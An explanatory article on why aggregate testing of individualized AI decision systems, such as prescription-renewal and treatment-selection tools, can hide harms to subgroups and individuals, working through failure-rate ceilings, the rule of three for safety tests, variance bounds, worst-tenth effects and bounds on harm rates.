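# Validating AI systems that make individualized decisions when aggregate testing hides subgroup harms

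## How a better average can leave some people worse off

Some AI systems make a separate decision for each person, such as what drug dose to give, where to place a patient in a triage queue or how to answer a request for medical advice. Developers and regulators mostly judge these systems by an average over everyone, such as the share of patients who recover. That average can rise even when the system leaves some people worse off than before, whether they belong to a recognizable group or are individuals nobody can identify. Validating the system, meaning establishing that people can rely on it, therefore takes more than an aggregate test.

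Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4 a request, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). By October the state had added three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's system advised renewing the prescription for 72% of requests, and the physicians who checked this advice agreed with 91% of it. Because the 91% figure combines all patients, it doesn't show whether disagreements were spread evenly or concentrated among people with several illnesses. It also doesn't measure patient outcomes. About three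 months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet on benefits. The office planned to collect data later on effects across specific patient populations.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action for each case from the recorded facts of that case. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) formally defines a policy as a mapping from observed characteristics to a treatment assignment, and notes that statisticians also call it a treatment regime. A predictor only outputs a score, such as a 30% risk of sepsis, and somebody else decides what to do about it.

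An accurate score can still lead to a bad action. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella because everyone knows umbrellas keep people dry. A forecast is much less helpful when nobody knows what the action will do. They compare two rules, one that helps the people at highest risk if left alone and another that helps the people whose outcomes would change most with help. Many homelessness services in the United States rank applicants by a score called the VI-SPDAT, which estimates the chance that someone without extra housing support will be homeless again within two years. The people at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most from housing support. Putting the worst-off first is a defensible choice, and Raji and colleagues ask only that organizations make it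 openly rather than let the tool they adopted decide it for them.

An accurate score can still lead to decisions that hurt people. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a medical center that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth, then gives the therapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and they now die sooner, as the model predicted. Such models are usually judged by how well they distinguish longer survivors from shorter ones, and by that measure this one does as well as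 before or better. Average survival also falls in this example because nobody gains, so a hospital that tracked overall survival might notice the harm. It would not notice if other patients gained enough to offset the loss.

### Potential outcomes and the baseline

Write Y(1) for how a patient would fare with a treatment and Y(0) for how the same patient would fare without it. These are the patient's *potential outcomes*, and only one of them ever happens. The difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0), is the *individual effect*, which nobody can observe. Averages of it are within reach. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, put the common ones into a single formula:

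τ(V) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V]

Here E stands for the mean over a population and V for whatever the analyst holds fixed. If V is empty, τ is the *average effect* over everyone. If V is membership in a group, τ is that group's average effect. If V is the full set of recorded characteristics, usually written X, τ is the *conditional effect*, abbreviated CATE. This is the finest average the records allow, but two patients with identical records can still respond in opposite ways.

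The same notation covers policies. Let Y(π) be a person's outcome when policy π chooses the action. The *policy value* is the mean of Y(π), which *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) describes as the expected outcome in the population "if that policy were deployed". A value means little without a *baseline*, written π₀ here, which is what would happen without the AI system. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) insist on naming a baseline because harm is inherently relative. A triage chatbot might do worse than a well-staffed clinic but better than no clinic, so whether it does harm depends on which of these is the baseline.

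The choice of outcome also matters, because a policy value computed from survival alone leaves out toxicity. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) cites KEYNOTE-189, a lung cancer trial in which adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival, while severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients who received it and 65.8% of those on placebo.

Suppose 70% of patients with an illness recover under the baseline, and a hospital brings in an AI system to choose their treatment.

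| Patients | Share of all patients | Recovery without the AI | Recovery with the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 70% | 73% | +3 points |
| Smaller group | 10% | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 70% | 71.5% | +1.5 points |

Out of 1,000 patients, 27 more recover in the larger group and 12 fewer in the smaller one, so total recoveries rise from 700 to 715. The system is an improvement by policy value, but the recovery rate falls by 12 percentage points in the smaller group, which contains one patient in ten.

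### Three different complaints

People who say that a system like this treats a group badly may mean any of three things. A *performance gap* is a difference between groups in accuracy or some other score. *Subgroup harm* means that a group does worse on average under the new policy, π₁, than it would have done under the baseline, π₀, so the mean of Y(π₁) − Y(π₀) within the group is below zero. Harm to individuals means that particular people do worse than they would have done under the baseline, whatever happens to their group's average. The share of such people is the *harm rate*.

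Comparing groups' final error rates does not show which groups a personalized model has made worse off. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained two models to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, one that used sex and age group and a generic one that did not. Using the extra information cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. However, error rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women aged 60 and over. For women under 30, it fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. A report that listed only the final error rates would show almost no gap between young men and young women, even though error had risen by almost three points for the men and fallen by more than 11 for the women. Women between 30 and 60 had the highest final error rate, 29.1%, although it was slightly lower than under the generic model.

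These are training errors, though the same pattern appeared in test data. The groups are also small, so 2.8 points among 49 young men is only one or two people. A screening error is not a health outcome, but the same arithmetic applies to recovery. If the hospital's system had raised recovery to 80% in the larger group and 72% in the smaller, it would have opened an 8-point gap without making either group worse off. A system can also close a gap while making one group worse off. If the larger group recovers at 66% under the baseline and the smaller at 76%, a system that brings both to 72% raises the average by five points but lowers the smaller group's recovery rate by four. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that methods that equalize performance can cause this kind of harm, since a developer can reach equality by making predictions worse for the groups that the model served well.

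A treatment can harm individuals even when there is no gap between subgroups and no subgroup is worse off on average. Scauda and colleagues discuss a much-debated numerical example, from Mueller and Pearl, of a treatment that lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. Among the women, it saves 28% and kills none. Among the men, it saves 49% but kills 21% who would have survived without it. In this invented example, an extra set of non-experimental data reveals how many people the treatment saved and how many it killed, but Scauda and colleagues point out that real data rarely do. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a more everyday example, in which half of a website's users click when shown the old version and half click when shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.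 Kallus concludes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

The result for the larger group in the hospital is also ambiguous. A rise from 70% to 73% could mean that the system rescued 3 patients in every 100 and hurt none, or that it rescued 13 and hurt 10.

The only dependence among the three complaints is that subgroup harm implies harm to individuals, because a group's average cannot fall unless somebody in it does worse. In the smaller group, at least 12 patients in 100 must have lost a recovery they would otherwise have had. Individuals can also be harmed when no subgroup is, so finding no subgroup harm does not establish the harm rate.

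When outcomes are amounts rather than yes or no, a group's average can mislead in another way. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) describes a hypothetical intervention that costs many low earners a little each month and gains a few high earners a lot. The mean salary can rise even though most people lose money.

Statisticians disagree about whether individual harm should guide decisions at all. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that it should not, and their case rests on a hypothetical choice among three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from death (1) to full cure without side effects (6):

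- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and five sixths keep the latent infection (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
- With weak antibiotics, five sixths develop a less resistant form (3) and one sixth recover without side effects (6).

Comparing the options in pairs, by how many patients would do better under each, leads in a circle here. By this measure, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, with between half and two thirds of patients better off. Weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones, by the same margin. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A clinic that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with something worse, by its own standard, than what it started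 with. Comparing average ranks avoids this circle because all three options average 3.5.

The objection is sound, but the circle arises only when each new treatment is compared just with the one it replaced, which a clinic can avoid. Anyone who updates an AI system version by version runs the same risk. In the example, a comparison with the original baseline would have revealed the loss. The example also shows that counting harmed people ignores severity, since a drop of one rank counts the same as a death. Measuring subgroup harm avoids the circle, because differences between averages add up from one version to the next, but it would not detect the harm to men in Mueller and Pearl's example. Scauda and colleagues accept that almost any policy will hurt someone, and they seek the highest policy value within a limit on expected harm. If there were not enough treatment for everyone, they would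 treat the women first.

### Why case-by-case action is harder to test

With one fixed treatment, a tester concerned about subgroups has to find out how each one responds. Bi and colleagues cite Gail and Simon's 1985 distinction between effects that differ in size and effects that differ in sign. If the choice depends only on whether the treatment helps, a single recommendation for everybody can be wrong for some groups only when the effect's sign differs between groups. If the choice also depends on side effects, cost or a minimum worthwhile benefit, differences in size matter too.

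With a policy, the action also varies from person to person. A treatment that helps every group can still lead to subgroup harm if the policy withholds it from one of them, as in the radiotherapy example. This could explain the smaller group's 12-point loss if doctors used to give everyone in it a drug that raised recovery by 24 points, and the system now withholds that drug from a random half. The same loss could occur if the system gives the whole group a new drug that suits other patients but lowers this group's recovery by 12 points. The hospital would see the same figure in both cases but would need a different fix for each.

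There is a subtler route as well. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, split the difference in mean outcome between two groups into parts. Apart from how the groups would fare with no treatment at all, they can differ in how often members receive it, in how much it helps on average, and in how well it reaches the members who benefit. Yu and Elwert applied this to college graduation and adult income, but the algebra holds for any yes-or-no treatment. Within a group,

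mean outcome = E[Y(0)] + E[D] × E[τ] + Cov(D, τ)

where D is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the rest, and τ is the individual effect. The covariance at the end is positive when treatment tends to go to those it helps.

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for half of each of two groups and lowers it by 20 points for the other half. The system treats half of each group. In one group, it picks exactly the people who benefit, so the recovery rate is 10 points higher than if nobody were treated. In the other, where its information is poor, it picks exactly the people the drug harms, so the rate is 10 points lower. A trial of the drug would show an average effect of zero in both groups, and an audit of prescribing would show equal treatment rates. The 20-point difference in the system's effect on the two groups comes entirely from which people it treats,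 so only a test of its treatment policy can detect it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Mathematical results show what passing an aggregate test can guarantee for groups, and how far any data can narrow down the harm rate. Randomized trials compare outcomes with and without the AI, but a trial large enough to measure an average effect is often too small to estimate the effect reliably in a tenth of its patients. Algorithms can search trial data for groups that fare differently, but researchers then have to check whether the differences appear in new data. Policies learned from data also need testing on new data, because they tend to look better than they are on the data used to develop them. Using records of past decisions costs less than running a trial, but the records help only where past practice sometimes included the action the new policy would take. For chatbots, much of the evidence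 comes from benchmark scores for separate groups and tests with simulated users, which don't measure outcomes in real patients. Monitoring after release follows real people, but usually without a comparable group to show how they would have fared under the baseline.

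## What a passed aggregate test proves about subgroups

An aggregate test yields one number for the whole population, and what testers can infer from it about a small group depends on what they measured. Some tests count failures, which are observable bad events such as an unsafe answer or a dangerous dose. Others measure net benefit, the average gain over the baseline. A low overall failure rate limits the rate in every group, because no group can have fewer than zero failures. Net benefit can be negative, so large gains in one group can offset large losses in another.

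### The ceiling on a group's failure rate

Suppose that a fraction e of all cases fail and that a group makes up a share p of cases. If the group's own failure rate is f, its failures amount to a fraction p × f of all cases. That fraction can't be larger than e, so

f ≤ e/p

An overall failure rate of 0.1% allows a rate of up to 10% in a group that makes up 1% of cases, and up to 1% in a group that makes up 10% of cases. A group reaches this maximum only if every failure occurs in it. For a given overall rate, the maximum depends only on the group's size, so it also applies to groups that nobody thought to check.

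*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) applies the same argument to prediction intervals, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. One way to make them right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up a tenth or more of patients is to make them right 99.5% of the time overall, since 0.5% of all patients is 5% of a tenth of them. But this makes the ranges much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do essentially better. They also offer a workable method for a weaker guarantee, which covers only groups of patients who resemble one another. Their theorem is about the width of prediction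 intervals, but it suggests that a developer who can name the groups that matter has an easier task than one who has to protect every conceivable group.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Testers never see the true failure rate. They see some number of tests, often with no failures at all, and have to work out how high the true rate could still be. If the rate is f and the n tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

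(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. No failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. No failures in 2,100 tests, the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, gives an upper bound of 0.14%.

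The rule came to AI from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized it in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites their warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding there is no risk. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial, and can do the same within age and gender groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

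Suppose an AI system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%. A group that makes up 1% of cases supplies only about 30 of those tests, so the bound for that group is 3/30, or 10%. In general, for n tests and a group with share p, the group's bound is 3/(np), which is the overall bound, 3/n, divided by p. Reporting that the group had no failures adds no information, because the overall result already implies it. If the group's true failure rate were 5%, all 30 of its tests would still pass about one time in five.

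When there are many groups, one advantage of working from the overall bound is that every group's ceiling holds at once if the true overall rate is below 0.1%. If testers instead calculate a separate 95% bound for each of 50 groups, each bound has its own chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5%.

Lowering the bound on the 1% group's failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests from that group. Testers can seek out those cases deliberately, but if they draw cases at random, they need around 300,000 in all, three times the number Kaur uses as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. Higher failure rates take far fewer tests to rule out. Kaur criticizes the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, pointing out that 299 clean tests rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, 3,000 clean random tests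 rule out a 1% failure rate in any group that makes up a tenth of cases.

All these figures assume independent tests, but developers often write test prompts as variations on a few templates, and a system that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. That raises the overall bound to about 0.34% and the ceiling for a 1% group to about 34%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. The correction may understate the problem for a small group, because all 30 of its tests could come from one or two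 templates.

Users receive individual answers, so testers also have to report the share of answers that are bad. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, listed four problem cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and Kaur notes that the card doesn't give the number of problem answers among the 1,640. Without that number, readers can't calculate the share.

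### Why a net benefit gives no such ceiling

Let a be the average effect of the new policy on everyone, g its average effect on a group with share p, and b its average effect on everyone else. Then a = p × g + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to

g = [a − (1 − p) × b] / p

For any fixed average a, the group does worse as everyone else does better. The hospital's overall gain of 1.5 points combines a gain of 3 points for nine tenths of patients with a loss of 12 points for the other tenth. The overall gain would be the same if the larger group gained 9.4 points and nobody in the smaller group recovered.

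To limit the group's loss, the hospital has to know how widely the effects vary. Let σ be the standard deviation of the effects across the population. Splitting the population into the group and everyone else accounts for part of the variance σ², namely

p × (g − a)² + (1 − p) × (b − a)²

Since the two averages have to balance, b − a equals −p(g − a)/(1 − p). Substituting this reduces the expression to (g − a)² × p/(1 − p). A part of the variance can't exceed the whole, so

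|g − a| ≤ σ × √((1 − p)/p)

Mathematicians have studied such bounds for decades. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (van Eekelen, 2024) mentions early versions by Mallows and Richter. In finance, the same formula gives the worst possible average loss in the tail of a portfolio when an investor knows only the mean and standard deviation. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) credits that result to papers from 2010 and 2011 and describes it as the largest value those two numbers allow.

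In the hospital, nine tenths of patients are 1.5 points above the average effect and one tenth are 13.5 points below it. The variance is 0.9 × 1.5² + 0.1 × 13.5² = 20.25, so the standard deviation is 4.5 points. For a tenth of patients, the square root is 3, so the bound is 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 points below the average of 1.5. That is a loss of 12 points, which is the smaller group's actual loss. The bound is exact because the calculation assumes one effect for everyone in the smaller group and another for everyone else, which is the worst case.

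The 4.5 points measure the spread between the two groups' averages. Individual effects vary much more, since each patient either gains a recovery, loses one or sees no change. Even if the system rescued 3 in every 100 patients in the larger group and hurt none, and hurt 12 in every 100 in the smaller group and rescued none, the standard deviation of individual effects would be about 20 points. The bound for a tenth of patients would then allow a loss of 58 points, which is too loose to reassure anyone. The 4.5-point figure is valid only for groups that the hospital can build from the two it has distinguished. The hospital can't calculate either figure from the overall average alone.

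### The worst-affected tenth

A hospital that does not know which groups to worry about can ask how the worst-affected tenth of patients fare, regardless of group. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, defines this measure as the average effect among the fraction α of people whom a change affects worst. In finance, this kind of tail average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The measure also works for a policy that chooses an action for each person, if each effect is measured against the baseline.

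Nobody can observe individual effects, so analysts cannot identify the tenth of patients who fared worst. They can instead estimate the conditional effect for each combination of recorded characteristics and average over the tenth of patients with the lowest values. Kallus proves that this average is never worse than the true average effect for the worst tenth, because the patients selected using the records are one possible tenth of the population, and the true worst tenth does at least as badly as any other.

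In the hospital example, the answer depends on what the staff write down.

| What the records contain | Average effect in the worst tenth, as estimated |
|---|---|
| Nothing that separates the two groups | +1.5 points |
| A marker shared by the whole smaller group and an equal number of other patients | −4.5 points |
| Membership of the smaller group | −12 points |

All three rows describe the same policy and the same patients. In the middle row, half the patients with the marker lose 12 points on average and the other half gain 3, so the average loss in the records is 4.5 points. Even the last row may be too favorable. If the system rescued 13 in every 100 patients in the larger group and hurt 10, more than a tenth of all patients lost a recovery, and the true worst tenth consists entirely of those patients.

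Kallus found the same dependence on recorded characteristics in a large French experiment on counseling for unemployed people. The case study considers a hypothetical switch from private agencies to a similar program run by a public agency. On average, the switch raised re-employment within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). Using all the recorded characteristics, including education, work experience, family situation and salary target, Kallus found a group of about 56% of job seekers for whom the average effect was negative, at 90% confidence. Using only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region, Kallus found no significant risk.

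The finding concerns the average over that group, most of whom might fare the same under either program. It does not mean that 56% of people would end up without a job because of the switch. The interval for the overall effect includes zero, so the switch might not help on average. But an agency that had recorded only the four characteristics would have had no warning of possible harm to this group.

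A rough model of who benefits can still provide evidence of harm, though more records do not always produce a finding of harm. Kallus shows that in a randomized experiment with enough data, a wrong model of the conditional effects makes the worst-affected group look better off than it is, never worse off. A clearly negative estimate is therefore good evidence of harm, but a positive one may only mean that the records or the model missed the harm.

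A positive estimate is reassuring only if the analyst can bound how much individual effects vary among people with the same records. If nobody's individual effect is more than b below the average for people with the same records, the true effect for the worst-affected group is at most b below the estimate. This bound can be useful for an outcome such as blood pressure, but it rarely helps with a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, because anyone who is prevented from recovering has an individual effect of −100 percentage points.

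Analysts can use the same kind of tail average for prediction errors, which they can observe once they know the right answer. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a model's average error in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. The analyst chooses which characteristics may define a subpopulation. The analyst can also certify a model by setting a maximum acceptable average error and finding the smallest share for which every subpopulation of that size or larger stays within the limit.

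Li and colleagues tried this on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose ideal dose can vary tenfold between patients. Their data covered 4,788 people. Errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so a report with separate tables for age and race would have missed much of the variation. When they used all recorded characteristics to define subpopulations, all four models did much worse on the worst 5% of patients, with squared errors up to six times the average. The e/p bound also applies here, because squared errors can't be negative, but it is much looser, at 20 times the average. The measured gap doesn't show whether those patients would be worse off with the model's dose than with one their doctor chose.

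In a second test, Li and colleagues compared four models that identify land use in satellite images. All were about 60% accurate on images from the same years as their training data. On later images, accuracy fell to 56% for a model built on CLIP, a system trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and to between 51% and 53% for the others. On images from Africa, even the CLIP model was right only 38% of the time, and the others were right 31% to 33% of the time. The worst-case measure, calculated from the earlier images alone, had favored the CLIP model even though the four models' average accuracy on those images was about the same.

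### When an aggregate result is enough

A developer can certify a maximum failure rate for every group above a given size by showing that the overall failure rate is low enough. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the developer has to show that the overall rate is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 independent tests with no failures.

A margin can also rule out subgroup harm if the hospital counts every patient who does not recover as a failure. Under the baseline, 30% of patients in each group fail to recover. If the AI system cut that to 3% overall, no tenth of patients could have a rate above 30%, so neither group could be worse off than before. Protecting every tenth of patients requires cutting bad outcomes to a tenth of the baseline rate, and even lower if a group was already doing better than average. Few systems will manage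 this. In the example, the AI leaves 28.5% of patients unrecovered, so the ceiling for any tenth of patients is 285%, which is too high to rule out any harm.

Limited variation in effects can also be enough to rule out subgroup harm. By the variance bound, no group making up a tenth of patients can be worse off on average if the overall average gain is at least three times the standard deviation of effects. For groups of a hundredth, the gain must be about ten times the standard deviation. With an average gain of 1.5 points, the standard deviation has to be at most half a point to protect every tenth. Even if a drug works much the same way in everyone, the policy's effects can still vary too much to meet this condition, because the policy may withhold the drug from some people.

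Sometimes there are grounds for believing that a system cannot make anyone worse off. If it can only add something helpful to what people already receive, every individual effect is zero or positive, and so is every group's average. An AI tool that marks extra spots on a scan for a radiologist to check meets this condition only if the radiologist doesn't start to skim the unmarked areas and false alarms don't lead to needless biopsies. A trial can refute the belief that nobody is made worse off by finding a group that does worse, but finding no such group does not confirm it.

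None of these routes works unless the test population matches the people who will use the system. The p in e/p is the group's share of the test cases. Suppose a group makes up 1% of test cases but 10% of real ones. An overall failure rate of 0.1% in testing still allows a failure rate of up to 10% in that group, so the system could fail in 1% of real cases, ten times the tested rate. If the tests leave a group out, they place no limit on that group's failure rate.

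Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries reflect ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts might still resemble what real attackers write. But a developer who wants to draw conclusions about ordinary users from a run with no failures has to show separately that the benchmark's prompts represent those users' queries.

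## Whether data can show how many individuals are harmed

Testers can count unsafe answers but not harmed patients, because nobody can observe individual effects. Even a randomized trial with unlimited participants usually cannot determine the harm rate, although it can narrow the range of possible values.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

With a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, there are four kinds of people. Some recover either way, some recover neither way, some recover only with the AI system (the rescued) and some recover only without it (the harmed). A trial measures two rates:

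recovery without the AI = share who recover either way + share harmed

recovery with the AI = share who recover either way + share rescued

The four shares also add up to 100%, so there are three equations for four unknowns. In Kallus's website example, half of the users shown each version click, so the share harmed by the change could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

| Users who | If the change affects nobody | If clicks on the two versions are unrelated | If the change affects everybody |
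|---|---|---|---|
| click on either version | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| click on neither | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| click only on the new version | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| click only on the old version (harmed) | 0% | 25% | 50% |

In every column, 50% of users would click if shown the old version and 50% would click if shown the new one, so all three columns would produce the same trial data. A larger trial would measure these two rates more precisely but would not show which column is true.

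Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it exactly. The average effect is identified in a randomized trial. Kallus proves that the harm rate is identified only in the very unusual case where, for practically every kind of person the two policies treat differently, the records predict with certainty what happens under at least one of the two actions.

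Giving each person both treatments in turn can show how many are harmed only if people respond the same way each time, and it is impossible when the outcome is death. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) describes a study in which volunteers took each of two formulations of a drug twice. The study found no evidence that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person. The average over all volunteers was a better guide to any one of them than that person's own results.

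### The narrowest range the data allow

Kallus also worked out the narrowest range that the data support. Take everyone with the same recorded characteristics, X, and let m₀ be their recovery rate without the AI and m₁ their rate with it. If m₁ is lower than m₀, at least the difference must be people who lost a recovery. At the other extreme, everyone harmed would have recovered without the AI, so they can't outnumber m₀. They also fail to recover with it, so they can't outnumber 1 − m₁. Averaging over all values of X gives

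lowest possible harm rate = E[max(m₀ − m₁, 0)]

highest possible harm rate = E[min(m₀, 1 − m₁)]

For the hospital from the earlier sections, the results are as follows.

| Patients | Recovery without and with the AI | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (90%) | 70% and 73% | 0% | 27% |
| Smaller group (10%) | 70% and 58% | 12% | 42% |
| Everyone, if the records show the group | 70% and 71.5% | 1.2% | 28.5% |
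| Everyone, if they don't | 70% and 71.5% | 0% | 28.5% |

Knowing each patient's group proves that the system harms at least 12 patients in every 1,000. It does not lower the upper bound, because in both groups the smaller of the two ceilings is the share of patients who fail to recover with the AI. Those shares average 28.5% however the hospital divides its patients.

Better predictions can lower the upper bound. Suppose the records instead split the patients into two halves, one that recovers 97% of the time with or without the AI, and one whose recovery rate rises from 43% to 46% with the AI. The overall rates are still 70% and 71.5%, but the upper bound is now the average of 3% and 43%, or 23%. In a simulation by Kallus, the range narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the records became more predictive.

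Knowing how often the AI changes the decision can help even more. If the system affects patients only through the choice of treatment, it can't harm anyone who would have received the same treatment without it. If a hospital found that the AI and its doctors chose different treatments for 5% of patients, the harm rate would be at most 5%, whatever the recovery rates.

In the French job-counseling experiment, Kallus used the bounds to prove that some changes of program would harm people. Kallus calculated the range for a switch in either direction between any two of three programs: standard benefits, private counseling and public counseling. Using the job seekers' characteristics raised the lower bound above zero for the switches from standard benefits to either kind of counseling and from private to public counseling, even after allowing for sampling error. It did not do so for the other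 three switches. The data still can't show which individuals a change would harm, but Kallus suggests looking first at people whose conditional effect is zero or negative.

In a large randomized experiment, Kallus's range is still valid if the model of how outcomes depend on the records is poor, but it is wider than necessary. An analyst who wants a narrower range has to assume something about how each person's two potential outcomes are related. Scauda and colleagues consider the assumption that people who would recover under one treatment are at least as likely as similar people to recover under the other. The upper bound for each kind of person then becomes m₀ × (1 − m₁), which lowers the hospital's overall upper bound from 28.5% to about 20%. The assumption is often plausible, but no trial can test it, because every way of pairing the outcomes produces the same data.

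### What people's own choices can add

Records of what people choose for themselves sometimes narrow the range further. This is how Mueller and Pearl arrived at exact figures in their example of a drug that helps men and women equally on average. In their imaginary trial, 49% of each sex recover with the drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, men choose for themselves, with these results:

| Men who | Recover | Don't recover | Total |
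|---|---|---|---|
| choose the drug | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| decline it | 21% | 9% | 30% |

If every man took the drug, 49% would recover, as in the trial. Men who choose the drug and recover make up that entire 49%, so men who decline it would never recover on it. If no man took it, 21% would recover. Men who decline the drug and recover make up that entire 21%, so men who choose it would never recover without it. The drug therefore rescues 49% of men and harms 21%. The women's trial results are identical, but the outcomes of their own choices differ, and the same reasoning puts their harm rate at zero.

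These exact answers depend on carefully chosen numbers. When Dawid and Senn kept the trial results but invented another set of choices, the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 12%, which is still narrower than the 0% to 21% that the trial alone allows. They also doubt that a trial and a set of everyday records ever cover the same kind of people, which the calculation requires. They point to TARGET, an arthritis study with two almost identical parts that both gave some patients the drug lumiracoxib. Patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and results for those on lumiracoxib differed between the parts.

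### Setting a limit on harm in advance

A developer who can't measure the harm rate may still be able to keep it below a limit. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a method that uses experimental data to decide whom to treat while keeping the harm rate within a chosen limit, α. The method applies to yes-or-no outcomes and measures harm against no treatment, so the policy can harm only the people it treats.

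For each new person, the method starts from the hypothesis that treatment would do harm, meaning that the person would have a good outcome without treatment and a bad one with it. The policy treats the person only if the data give strong enough evidence against this hypothesis.

Ideally, that evidence would come from past participants known to have been harmed, but nobody can know who they are, so Jin and Egami use proxy labels. They flag every treated participant who had a bad outcome and every untreated participant who had a good one. These rules flag anyone susceptible to harm, whichever arm of the experiment they were in. They also flag many other people, such as treated participants who would have done badly anyway, so the flags overstate the harm.

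Selective calibration reduces the overstatement. Suppose that, among people with certain characteristics, 90% do well with treatment and 60% do well without it. Then 10% of the treated participants and 60% of the untreated ones are flagged. Both percentages are upper bounds on the harm rate for this group, so the method keeps only the treated participants, who give the smaller upper bound. The 10% is also Kallus's upper bound for this group. In practice, a model fitted on separate data predicts which arm gives the smaller upper bound.

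The version of the method that aims for the best average outcome then ranks people by their predicted gain divided by their highest possible harm rate. The new person's p-value is

p = (1 + flagged participants who rank at least as high) / (1 + all participants kept)

The policy treats the person if p is at most α and the predicted gain is positive. With 999 participants kept and α set at 2.5%, it treats only people who have at most 24 flagged participants ranked equal to or above them.

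We can see why this works by lining up the 999 participants and the new person, with those susceptible to harm at the front in order of rank and everyone else behind them. The new person comes from the same population, so every place in the line is equally likely, and the chance of being among the first 25 is at most 2.5%. A susceptible person with a p-value of 2.5% or less must be among those 25, because everyone truly susceptible is flagged and at most 24 other flagged people rank as high. The chance that the policy harms the new person is therefore at most 2.5%.

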